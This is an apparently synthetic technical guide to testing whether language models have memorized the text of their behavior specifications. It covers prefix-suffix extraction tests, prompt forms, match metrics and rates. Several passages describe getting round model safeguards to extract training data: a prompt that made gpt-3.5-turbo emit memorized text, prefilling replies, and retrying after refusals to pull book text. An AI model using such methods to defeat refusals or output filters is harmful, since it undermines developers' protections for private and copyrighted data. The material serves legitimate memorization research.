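# Testing Whether a Language Model Has Memorized the Text of Its Specification

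## What is being tested, and how a specification gets into a model

A verbatim extraction test checks whether a language model can reproduce a given text word for word from memory. Researchers built such tests to measure how much of its training data a model stores, largely out of concern about private information in that data. The tests also work on specifications, the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers only partly describe how they use these documents in training, and a verbatim test is one of the few ways an outsider can find out whether a model has memorized the wording.

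The tester splits a clause from the specification into a prefix, which the model receives, and a suffix, which the model has to supply without a copy of the document in its prompt or a search tool that could fetch one. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the sentence "Above all else, the assistant must adhere to this Model Spec." If the model receives "Above all else, the assistant" and outputs "must adhere to this Model Spec", the clause counts as a verbatim match. Repeating the test with many clauses gives a match rate.

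This clause is a rather weak test item. Six words is a short span, and "must adhere to" follows naturally from such an opening, so a model that had never processed the Model Spec might guess all or most of the suffix. Much of the work in designing a test goes into ruling out correct guesses. No published study appears to report controlled, clause-by-clause rates for a published specification, so the methods have to come from research on books, web text and other training data. How well they carry over to specifications is an open question.

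### The two documents

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it often since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the version released on October 29, 2026 reorganizes the guidance around five values.

These revisions change the words a test depends on. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the document's highest authority level from "Platform" to "Root". In October 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it stopped calling the model "the assistant" and began calling it "GPT". The clause quoted above therefore comes from an older version, and a model trained only on the newest text could fail to reproduce it but still recite the current wording perfectly.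 The changes also help date the copy a model learned from, because a model that writes "Platform" where later versions have "Root" probably learned from one older than September 2025.

Anthropic's document has a shorter public history, as the company published it on January 21, 2026. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. The document still has no single official wording. The PDF has "all our other guidance", while the web page, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, has "all of our other guidance", so a perfect recitation of one copy would fail an exact comparison with the other. Quotations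 from an older Claude constitution, a list of standalone principles, also circulate under the same name.

Anthropic describes its constitution as written primarily for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans (employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers) as the Spec's primary audience. Claude models may therefore get more direct training on their document than OpenAI's models get on theirs, but this is only a guess, since a text meant for people can still go into a training set.

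### How the text can reach a model

The simplest route is through pretraining data, and it requires no decision by the developer. Both companies released their documents under Creative Commons CC0, which lets anyone copy them for any purpose without asking, and OpenAI also put the source of the Model Spec on GitHub. Copies, excerpts and news reports spread from there. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses huge collections of text, much of it from the web. These collections can include full copies of the documents as well as quotations, so any company's model can learn the text this way. If a third developer's model completes clauses of the Model Spec, the most likely explanation is that its pretraining data contained the page, and the same could explain completions by OpenAI's own models. However, a web crawl that ended in 2025 cannot contain wording introduced in a 2026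 version.

Developers can also write new documents about a specification and train a model on them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a pretrained model on documents with alignment-relevant content, written in the style of pretraining text and without a chat's user-and-assistant format. It generally comes before supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations) and reinforcement learning (training on scored outputs). In the paper's experiments, another model expands a short description of a fact, rule or motivation into a varied set of documents. The researchers mix these one to one with ordinary pretraining text and vary the total amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Two rounds of fine-tuning follow, so a later test can detect only the wording that the model still remembers after both.

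Anthropic works in a similar way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains on synthetic documents about the constitution, some framed as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and others as how Claude tends to behave. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study that trained a small Llama model on documents about compassion, treats its own midtraining as mechanically equivalent to that method and says it uses standard next-token prediction, as in pretraining. So the model trains on a clause quoted in a synthetic document just as it would on a web copy. If the document only discusses the clause, the model may learn the rule without ever processing its exact wording. That difference is decisive for a verbatim test, and outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of document a developer used.

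The most direct way to get a specification into a model is to train on its text. Anthropic states that it uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude generates several kinds of data from it, including data that helps the model learn and understand the document. Anthropic does not say how often the original text appears in training, or at which stage. At least one case fits direct training. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long document about its values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was part of training.

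A specification can shape a model through examples that do not contain it. In context distillation, a model writes answers with certain instructions or a document in its prompt, and the developer then removes that material and trains on the questions and answers alone. Kutasov and colleagues did this with short instructions. For another dataset, they split the constitution into sections and generated scenarios in which a user asks for advice on a difficult ethical problem. Claude drafted and improved the user's message, then wrote a reply under a prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution. Finally, it reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to match that section. The trained model learns from the advice in these replies, which might occasionally include a phrase from the constitution, although the procedure does not call for quoting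 it.

Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, applies the same idea to a model's reasoning. The model works through a request with the relevant rules in its prompt, and OpenAI then removes the rules and trains on the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning can quote the rules, this probably leaves more of their wording in the training data than distilling answers alone. OpenAI says the method helps but is an incomplete solution. Academic work has moved toward automating the whole step. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes a framework that generates training data directly from a specification, for developers who must adapt an existing model quickly when a policy changes. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI is also exploring new training methods to help its models internalize the principles of the October 2026 version.

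When a specification reaches a model through any route involving the developer, the text used in training may differ from the published text. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Model Spec may not include every detail, and refers to more detailed policies behind it. A test based on the public version could therefore come back negative even if the model was trained heavily on an internal draft.

### Tokens and generation probability

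A language model produces text one token at a time. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same clause can contain more tokens in one model than in another. At each step the model computes the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again.

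The probability of a whole suffix follows from these steps. Write $p$ for the prefix and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ for the tokens of the suffix $x$. Then

$$P(x \mid p) = P(x_1 \mid p)\cdot P(x_2 \mid p, x_1)\cdots P(x_k \mid p, x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given the prefix and the correct tokens before it. The product is the generation probability, which is how likely the model is, under stated sampling settings, to produce this exact suffix after this exact prefix.

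The probability of an exact match is the product of the per-token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces a six-token suffix 53% of the time and a fifty-token suffix about 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it produces the fifty-token suffix about 61% of the time. At 0.5, producing that suffix once would take more than a quadrillion attempts on average. So an exact match on a long passage means the model was close to certain at nearly every step.

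However, a model can be nearly certain of a suffix without having memorized it. A model asked to continue a list of the months will be just as certain, and specifications also contain predictable stock phrases. The generation probability measures how strongly a model favors a suffix, but determining whether it does so because it trained on that passage requires comparison texts.

### Memorized, discoverable, extractable

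The usual vocabulary comes from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). The paper counts a string from the training set as memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it verbatim. It then distinguishes two ways of showing this, which had given very different results in earlier studies.

A suffix $x$ of a training passage is discoverably memorized if the model outputs $x$ when given the passage's prefix $p$. The term "discoverable memorization" comes from earlier work by Carlini and others. A training string is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Researchers tightened this definition in 2026, so older and newer figures for "extractable" text do not measure quite the same thing.

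Nasr and colleagues drew this distinction because earlier estimates of memorization differed widely. Given about 50 tokens of true context, many models reproduced roughly 1% of their training data. The best-known attack without such access, on the early model GPT-2, had verifiably recovered only about 600 sequences, or about 0.00001% of the training set. Either true prefixes were much better prompts, or the attacks had been extracting a lot of training data that nobody could recognize. To find out, Nasr and colleagues tested nine models whose training data were public. They prompted each with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens per model, and searched the training set for matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output tokens were memorized, including hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct 50-token strings per model. Most of the gap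 had therefore arisen because earlier work failed to identify memorized text in the output.

They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, in news articles written after the training data had been collected, and they doubled that figure to be safe, which gave the threshold of 50 tokens. The six-word suffix in the opening example is far shorter than that.

A test on a published specification uses true prefixes, so it resembles the test for discoverable memorization. Checking the output is easy because there is only one document to search. But Nasr and colleagues' definition assumes that the passage was in the training set, and an outsider seldom knows this for a commercial model. The tester therefore has to infer from a match that the model was trained on the passage.

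A failed test is harder to interpret, because chat training can hide memorized text without removing it. Under ordinary prompting, gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, appeared to have memorized almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues then found a prompt that made it drop its conversational style and emit training data 150 times as often. They recovered over ten thousand training examples for about $200 in queries. The prompt was specific to that model, but any chat model that responds to the first half of a clause with a polite question may still have memorized the rest.

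### Reciting a rule and following it

A verbatim test detects only whether a model can reproduce the exact text of a rule, which is easy to confuse with other things a model can do with that rule. For example, one passage of the Model Spec explains that a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. A model might complete that passage word for word, which is verbatim recall. It might instead explain the point in different words, correctly cite swearing as a matter the Spec leaves to a guideline, or swear when a user asks for a pirate.

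Developers mostly care about the last. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. A model could do well on all of them without being able to finish a single sentence of the document from memory. In Anthropic's advice data, the constitution had a large effect on behavior through training examples that didn't need to quote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its replies with the constitution in view, the rate of misaligned behavior in the trained model rose to 19%, about nineteen times the rate with the step included.

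Conversely, a model may learn to recite the constitution perfectly without acting on it, which Kutasov and colleagues name as a key risk of training on documents. They think their models avoided this to some degree, because the models that scored higher on factual recall of the constitution also tended to behave better. But a model can recall what the document contains without recalling its exact wording, so their result doesn't show how much of the constitution those models could have reproduced verbatim.

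## Choosing the passages and the prompts

Both specifications change over time, so the tester should first save a dated copy and record which version it is. If the developer has published the cutoff date for the model's training data, the version should be older than that date. Where two versions of a clause differ, as with "Platform" and "Root" in the Model Spec, testing both wordings is better than guessing which one the model learned.

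The training copy might have come from the source file on GitHub, a crawler's extract of the web page, a PDF or an internal draft. These can differ in heading marks, asterisks, link addresses, quotation marks and line breaks. If a prefix has a link address in the middle, a model that learned the sentence without one may fail to continue it correctly. Plain text is the safest default for the prompts. A second run with the original markup takes little extra work, and if it gives many more matches, the model probably learned from a copy that had the markup.

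The prefix should also end with a complete word and no space after it. A prefix that ends halfway through a word produces an unusual sequence of tokens, and so does one that ends in a space, because most tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) join a space to the word after it. In either case, the model may fail on a passage it has memorized.

### Clauses or fixed windows

The tester can divide the document into its clauses or into windows of equal length. Results for clauses are easy to interpret because each match belongs to a particular rule. But clauses vary in length, so the match rate mixes easy and hard items. Fixed windows are easier to compare with each other and with published results, although they often start in the middle of one rule and end in the middle of the next. A workable compromise is to calculate the overall rate from windows and note which clauses each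 suffix covers.

Tests commonly use a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) always tested the last 50 tokens of a sequence and varied the length of the prefix. In their data, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters or 25 words, which they considered well over the length of a typical English sentence. Fifty tokens of a specification probably contain more words, because a specification is in plain English and their data included a lot of computer code.

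A specification of 14,000 tokens yields at most 140 separate 100-token windows, and one of 35,000 tokens, roughly the length of Anthropic's constitution, yields at most 350. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues could draw samples of about 50,000 sequences from their training set. With 140 windows, a single match moves the rate by 0.7 percentage points, so low rates are hard to tell from zero. For example, *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, reproduced 0.74% of the 50-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles in its training set. At that rate, 140 independent windows would give about one match on average, and about a third of such tests would find none. A model that its developer trained repeatedly on the specification should reproduce much more of it, but a small test could easily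 miss the weaker memorization that comes from a few web copies.

Separate windows also leave half the text untested, since the words in the prefixes never serve as suffixes. Starting a new window every 50 tokens solves this, because each suffix becomes the next prefix, and gives 279 windows for the same 14,000 tokens. In their tests on whole books, Cooper and colleagues overlapped the windows much more heavily, so that many shifted suffixes covered each character. Heavy overlap is a good way to map which parts of a document a model has memorized, but it adds few independent samples, because neighboring windows share most of their text and one memorized paragraph can produce dozens of matches.

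### How long a prefix to give

A test finds more memorization when the prefix is longer. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450. They had deliberately filled this test set with text that occurred many times in training, so the percentages don't carry over to a specification, but the increase with prefix length probably does. They called this the discoverability phenomenon, meaning that a model reproduces some memorized text only when given enough of the text before it.

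Newer models show the same pattern. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, used 50,000 passages of web text to measure the probability that three chat-trained models gave to the 32 tokens after a prefix. They counted a passage as exposed if the model gave all 32 tokens together a probability above roughly one in ten million. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 318 passages were exposed in at least one test condition with a 32-token prefix, 593 with a 64-token prefix and 858 with a 128-token prefix.

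*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that longer prefixes should reveal more only where there is more memorized text to find, and that they should not let a model reproduce text unique to a document outside its training data. This eases the concern that a long prefix makes any text easier to guess, though less for a specification's stock phrases than for its distinctive parts.

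Long prefixes leave few separate windows in a short document. With 450 tokens of context and a 50-token suffix, 14,000 tokens contain only 28. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that short prefixes at the very beginning of the context window (all the text the model can process at once) trigger verbatim recall best, and that recall drops sharply as the prefix moves further in. This partly conflicts with the advice to use long prefixes, so it makes sense to test at least two lengths, say 50 and 200 tokens, and to put nothing in front of the prefix that the test doesn't need.

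Small differences in a prompt's wording can matter even more than its length. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the prompt "pi is 3.14159" led GPT-2 to output the first 799 digits of pi with greedy decoding. A more sophisticated search method had produced fewer digits from a less descriptive prompt.

### Passages to mark before testing

Some passages will produce matches in models that never trained on the specification. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the test sequences Carlini and colleagues gave it, although it had trained on a different dataset. A model of similar size that had trained on the dataset the sequences came from completed 40%. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions of the same few tokens and common phrases. To avoid counting such matches, Nasr and colleagues discarded those with low entropy (roughly, little variety),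 such as lists of numbers and repeated whitespace.

A model may correctly complete a specification's headings, numbered lists and stock phrases without having memorized the rest of its text. Once a list's pattern is clear, the next number and the first words of the next item are easy to predict. Headings repeat in the table of contents and in links, so a model may know them well without knowing the text below them. License notices are an even clearer case, because both specifications are under CC0 and a model could learn the wording of a CC0 notice from many other pages.

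Sentences borrowed from elsewhere cause a similar problem. Cooper and colleagues chose *Sunrise on the Reaping* as a recent novel that Llama 3.1 could not have memorized, but found that it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had learned from other sources. A specification can also borrow a proverb, a legal definition or a sentence from an older company policy. Searching for each suffix on web pages older than the specification will catch many of these. Later quotations of the specification are harder to handle, because a match on one of its best-known sentences may come from news articles alone.

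The tester should mark all these passages before seeing any results and then report the match rate with and without them. Marking them afterwards makes it too easy to keep or discount matches according to the result the tester wants.

### Four ways to prompt the model

The simplest prompt is the bare prefix, given to a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to chat. A base model only continues text, so no other behavior interferes with recall. But developers of commercial systems seldom give testers access to one, and the result doesn't show what the model learned in later stages of training. If a developer introduced its specification during fine-tuning, the base model will fail the test even though the finished product might recite every clause. When a chat model's weights are public, the tester can avoid this problem by giving that model the bare prefix too, as Satvaty and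 colleagues did in their main experiments.

Most people can only reach a commercial model through a chat template, the fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The prefix then sits in the user's message, and the model has to produce the suffix after the marker. The test therefore assumes that the model can recall the suffix despite the marker, although the two halves of the clause were probably never separated this way in training. Satvaty and colleagues found that adding the template substantially lowered measured memorization for all three models and every prefix length they tested. A chat model may also respond to the clause with a comment, an answer or a clarifying question instead of continuing it. An instruction such as "continue this text exactly" makes such responses less likely but doesn't remove the marker.

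The tester can also prefill the answer, which means putting the prefix at the start of the model's own reply so that the continuation directly follows it. For a closed chat model, this comes closest to a bare continuation. It works only if the API (the interface through which programs send requests to the model) accepts an unfinished answer and adds nothing after it. Some systems may reject the request, or treat the prefilled text as a complete message and start a new one. Support can differ even between models from the same developer, so the tester should check the current documentation for the exact model. The tester can also try prefilling the first half of a well-known line. If the reply picks up at the next word, prefilling probably works. A model that reasons before it answers may still put that reasoning between the prefix and the suffix.

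Finally, the tester can ask the model to recite a named section. The prompt contains none of the text, so a long exact recitation is strong evidence of memorization. A failure is less informative than with the other three kinds of prompt, because the model may refuse to recite or may not connect the wording with the document's title and the section's name. A model that lacks this connection can still complete every sentence when given the first half. The model may also produce a fluent paraphrase, mix two versions, or invent a plausible section that doesn't exist.

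Any text placed before the prefix can affect the result. Satvaty and colleagues compared bare prefixes with the same prefixes preceded by a related or an unrelated document. Strongly memorized passages stayed above their threshold in all three conditions. Passages close to the threshold often crossed it, usually because the extra text pushed them below, though some passed only when it was there. A specification test therefore needs the same instructions for every passage, since changing them can alter the rate for weakly memorized clauses.

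### Prompts that leak the answer

A prompt can also contain the text that the model is supposed to remember. In a deliberately absurd test of this problem, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct passages and asked it to repeat them word for word. The passages were the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from the training data and of 3,000 articles that postdated it. The model reproduced 70.1% of the passages from the training data and 70.6% of the newer ones. Without the newer articles, the 70% rate could have been mistaken for extraction of memorized text, even though it measured only copying.

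The same mistake can be harder to spot. One published method searches automatically for a prompt that makes the model output a target text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues loosened the success condition somewhat and got Llama 2 13B to pass with a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also passed with a remark basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The prompt for Brunson's remark was 22 tokens long, one fewer than the remark itself, and contained several of its main words.

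A tester who keeps rewording a prompt until the model produces the clause is running a similar search by hand. To guard against this, the tester can settle the wording on a few passages and then leave those passages out of the results. The prefix can also give away the suffix, because specifications often state a rule in an overview and repeat it in a later section. If a 200-token prefix includes an earlier statement of the rule, the model can copy it instead of recalling it. A simple program can flag every suffix that shares a long run of words with its prefix.

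Commercial products can also expose the model to the text during a test. A model with web search can find either specification in one query. A hidden system prompt, which the operator puts before the conversation and the user doesn't see, may quote the developer's guidelines. If the tester corrects a wrong answer by pasting the true text, the model can draw on it in every later answer in that conversation. Some products also carry notes from one conversation to the next.

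The safest set-up is an API with all tools switched off, no system prompt from the tester, and a new conversation for each passage. A few passages from a version of the specification that came out after the model are a useful check. If the model correctly completes several long passages of new wording, something in the set-up is supplying the text.

### Refusals and filters

The test can also make the opposite error, because a model may score zero for reasons unrelated to memory. A chat model may decline to recite a document because it treats the request as an attempt to extract training data or confidential instructions. Nasr and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some types of requests, including those related to training data extraction. A separate program can also check the output and block it or cut it short when it resembles a protected text. The CC0 license gives developers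 little legal reason to block either specification, but an automatic filter may block text regardless of its license.

The tester should record refusals, blocked answers and wrong continuations in separate columns. Only a wrong continuation shows that the model continued the passage with different text, and even that is weak evidence against memorization. Filters that block answers tend to leave traces, such as an empty reply, an error code, or an answer that breaks off at the same word each time.

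A useful check is to run the same prompt with a text that almost any large model can recite, such as the Gettysburg Address. If the model refuses or paraphrases, the prompt form is at fault, and a score of zero on the specification is not evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. If the model recites the address perfectly, the prompt form works in general, but the model could still be reluctant to quote its own rules.

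### What models reproduce without a true prefix

Tests with true prefixes measure what a model can reproduce with the tester's help, not how often memorized text appears in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures both on the same models, calling the first capability and the second propensity.

The researchers used three base models with public training data: Comma, which has 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further on data with a large share of Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. They gave each model five kinds of input. For the two kinds made of ordinary sentences, they removed any sentence that occurred in the training data. They sampled ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, or 10,000 outputs when there was no fixed set of prompts, and searched the full training corpus for matches. The table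 gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The ranges cover four pairs of model and corpus because the researchers tested DFM Decoder on both its Danish and its English data.

| Input | Outputs with 50 or more tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| Nothing but a start-of-document marker | 1.9–41.4% |
| One common word | 3.3–10.9% |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
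| A sentence close in subject and style to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |

So ordinary sentences brought out far less training text than true prefixes did. To put the comparison into one number, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score

$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c},$$

where $f_p$ is the rate for a non-adversarial input and $f_c$ the rate for true prefixes. A score of 0.5 means that both reproduce equally much. For ordinary sentences, the score based on near-verbatim overlap was between 0.02 and 0.20.

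The first row of the table complicates this, because OLMo 3 produced long stretches of training text in 41.4% of its outputs with no prompt, against 9.0% with true prefixes, which gives a score of 0.82. In three of the four pairs, the rate without a prompt matched or exceeded the rate with true prefixes. Much of the text reproduced without a prompt occurs many times in the training data, such as licenses, code and templates. A specification is unlikely to turn up this way unless it was just as common in training.

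In the same experiment, 9.0–13.6% of outputs after a true prefix contained a long match, but only 1.0–2.2% continued with the next 50 tokens of the document that the prefix came from. The other matches came from different documents. A specification test looks for one particular continuation, so the right comparison for its results is the 1.0–2.2% figure. Comparing them with the 9.0–13.6% figure would make the model's recall of the specification look too weak.

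Barmina and colleagues tested only base models and warn against applying their results to chat models, because later training can make a model more or less likely to reproduce text. They also left for future work prompts that mention a document's title or topic without quoting it, so their rates don't cover a plain request to recite a section of a specification.

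## Deciding what counts as a match and computing the rate

The tester needs a rule for deciding whether the model's continuation is close enough to the true text. Common rules can disagree about the same output. This example reuses the Model Spec clause, with "Above all else, the assistant" as the prefix and "must adhere to this Model Spec" as the suffix. Of three invented outputs, one is identical to the suffix, one has "conform" in place of "adhere", and one is a faithful paraphrase. The table treats each word as one token.

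| Rule | "must adhere to this Model Spec" | "must conform to this Model Spec" | "has to obey this whole document" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Edit distance | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Longest shared run | 6 of 6 words | 4 of 6 words | 1 of 6 words |
| Embedding similarity | 1 | Probably high | Probably high |

### Exact match

An output passes this rule only if every token equals the corresponding token of the suffix. An exact match on a long suffix is unlikely to happen by chance. The drawback is that an output with one missing comma is scored the same as a completely wrong one. Anthropic's web page and PDF differ by a single "of", so an output that reproduces one version exactly can fail when compared with the other.

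The tester can avoid some of these failures by normalizing both texts, which means removing differences in formatting before comparing them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, made quotation marks and dashes uniform, removed the underscores that marked italics in their copies of the books, and converted the text to lower case. They left most other punctuation alone and split the text at spaces, so "else," and "else" still counted as different words, and a changed comma would still break an exact match. For a specification, it makes sense to also remove the markup.

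Exact matching can miss a lot of memorized text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B when they required the exact suffix, and 2.57% when they also accepted close variants.

### Edit distance

Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the output into the true suffix. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, counts substitutions, insertions and deletions. An output $y$ is a near-verbatim match for a suffix $x$ if

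$$\mathrm{Lev}(y, x) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the exact-match rule again.

A simpler version, Hamming distance, compares the two texts position by position, so one extra word can greatly increase the distance. If the model writes "must always adhere to this Model Spec", the word "always" shifts every later word by one position. The first six words then differ from the suffix in five positions, the same Hamming distance as for the paraphrase. The Levenshtein distance is only 1, or 2 if the tester cuts the output to six words first.

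The number of edits allowed has to scale with the length of the suffix. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token suffix, a tenth of the text. Allowing five edits in the six-word Model Spec clause would let the paraphrase pass, although it shares only two words with the original. A tenth of six words is less than one edit, so a clause this short needs an exact match.

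Some researchers use a similarity score instead, which adjusts for length:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(y, x)}{\max(|y|, |x|)}.$$

Testers often measure similarity in characters instead of tokens, and 0.9 is one common cutoff. The output with "conform" scores 0.81 and fails. An output that instead replaced "this" with "the" would score 0.93 and pass, although both outputs have one wrong word. Which word is wrong matters much less on a 50-token suffix, because one word is a small part of the text.

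There is no natural cutoff. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) used character-level similarity alongside BLEU, a machine translation score based on the short word sequences two texts share. According to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), the researchers chose a BLEU cutoff of 0.75 by looking at examples. A tester can do the same with a few practice passages, as long as the cutoff then stays fixed for the real test.

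Edit distance also does not measure meaning. "Must not adhere to this Model Spec" differs from the original by one inserted word but reverses the rule. It may still count as a near match when testing for memorized wording, but it does not show that the model knows the rule.

### Longest shared run of words

The third rule takes the longest unbroken sequence of words that appears in both texts and divides its length by the length of the suffix. The sequence can be anywhere in the output, which is useful with chat models because they may write "Here is the continuation" first or repeat the prefix. Under the other two rules, the tester has to remove such additions by hand.

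Ahmed and colleagues used this score for a first check on whether a system could continue a book, and required a run of at least 60% of the true continuation. They didn't treat passing as proof of memorization. With the 60% cutoff, the output with "conform" passes because "to this Model Spec" is four of the six words. The output with "the" instead of "this" fails because its longest run, "must adhere to", is half the suffix. The character-based cutoff gives the opposite result for both outputs.

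The length of the longest matching run depends heavily on where the errors are. If a model reproduces a 50-word suffix but changes every tenth word, it gets 90% of the words right and has an edit distance of 5, but its longest run is only nine words. If the five errors are all at the end, the longest run is 45 words.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A separate model computes one for the output and one for the suffix, and scales both to length 1. Their similarity is the dot product

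$$\mathrm{sim}(y, x) = e(y) \cdot e(x),$$

where $e(y)$ and $e(x)$ are the two embeddings. Identical texts score 1. The exact scores for the other two outputs would depend on the embedding model, but both mean nearly the same as the original, so they should be high.

Embedding similarity is a poor test of verbatim recall because a model that has learned only the content of a rule can still get a high score. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to credit matching content, and one of its pairs scores 0.986 by embedding but only 0.699 by edit similarity. For a specification test, the embedding score is best reported separately, as a measure of whether the model has learned the content. If a clause has a high embedding score and a large edit distance, the model has probably learned its content but did not reproduce its wording.

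### Near-verbatim recall of a long text

These rules work for short suffixes. If the model recites several pages, a single edit distance for the whole output is less useful, because one skipped paragraph can add hundreds of edits even if everything else is perfect. Ahmed and colleagues designed a score for this situation, which they call near-verbatim recall. It counts only long passages that appear in the same order in the output and the source, and the calculation has four steps:

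1. Find the longest run of words shared by the two texts. Then search the text before it and the text after it in the same way, until no shared runs remain. The result is an ordered list of matching blocks.
2. Join neighboring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words in both texts and the two gaps differ by at most one word. Discard every block with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, if the two gaps differ by at most three. Discard every block with fewer than 100 matching words.
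4. Add up the matching words in the blocks that are left, and divide by the length of the source.

If $m$ is the number of matching words and $|B|$ the number of words in the book, then

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}.$$

In one passage of *Frankenstein*, small differences in formatting split the text into six blocks, none long enough to pass step 3 on its own. Joined together, they form one block that covers 150 words of the book, but only the 141 words that match are counted.

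The score is deliberately strict. It excludes short matches, which could be coincidence, and can exclude memorized text that the model produces out of order. Repeated passages count once. A retelling with the same characters and plot adds to the score only if it contains a long stretch of the original wording.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four. They gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the continuation passed the first check, they kept asking for more without supplying more of the book's text. Some models refused at first. The table gives near-verbatim recall for four of the thirteen books, taken from the paper's detailed results.

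| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *1984* | *The Hobbit* | *Beloved* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.3% | 95.5% | 70.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Grok 3 | 69.0% | 9.6% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The paper's abstract has slightly higher figures for *Harry Potter*: 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. By either set of figures, three of the models reproduced more than two thirds of the book. Some passages were very long, up to 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and guessing can't explain a match of that length. The researchers also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models passed the first check.

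Ahmed and colleagues rightly warn against ranking the models by these numbers. They used different settings for each model, chosen to produce as much text as possible, and mostly report the single best run. GPT-4.1's low score for *Harry Potter* also reflects its refusal to continue past the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more text. A low recall score can therefore mean that the run ended early.

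Near-verbatim recall suits a specification test in which the model recites a whole section or document, but not one that tests single clauses, because a 40-word clause can never reach the 100-word minimum. Lowering the minimum would solve this but would allow more coincidental matches, so the tester would have to check the new minimum against controls. A model could also lose credit for some sections if it recites them in an older order, since OpenAI has reorganized the Model Spec over time. Scoring each section separately avoids this.

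### Three rates from one document

After applying a match rule to each passage, the tester has to combine the results into a rate. The simplest rate is the share of clauses, which is the number of clauses that pass divided by the number tested. The share of windows is the same calculation for windows of equal length.

Coverage measures how much of the text lies inside passages that passed. Let $M$ be the set of windows whose suffixes pass, $\mathrm{span}(z)$ the set of character positions in the suffix of window $z$, and $L$ the length of the document in characters. Then

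$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\bigcup_{z \in M} \mathrm{span}(z)\right|.$$

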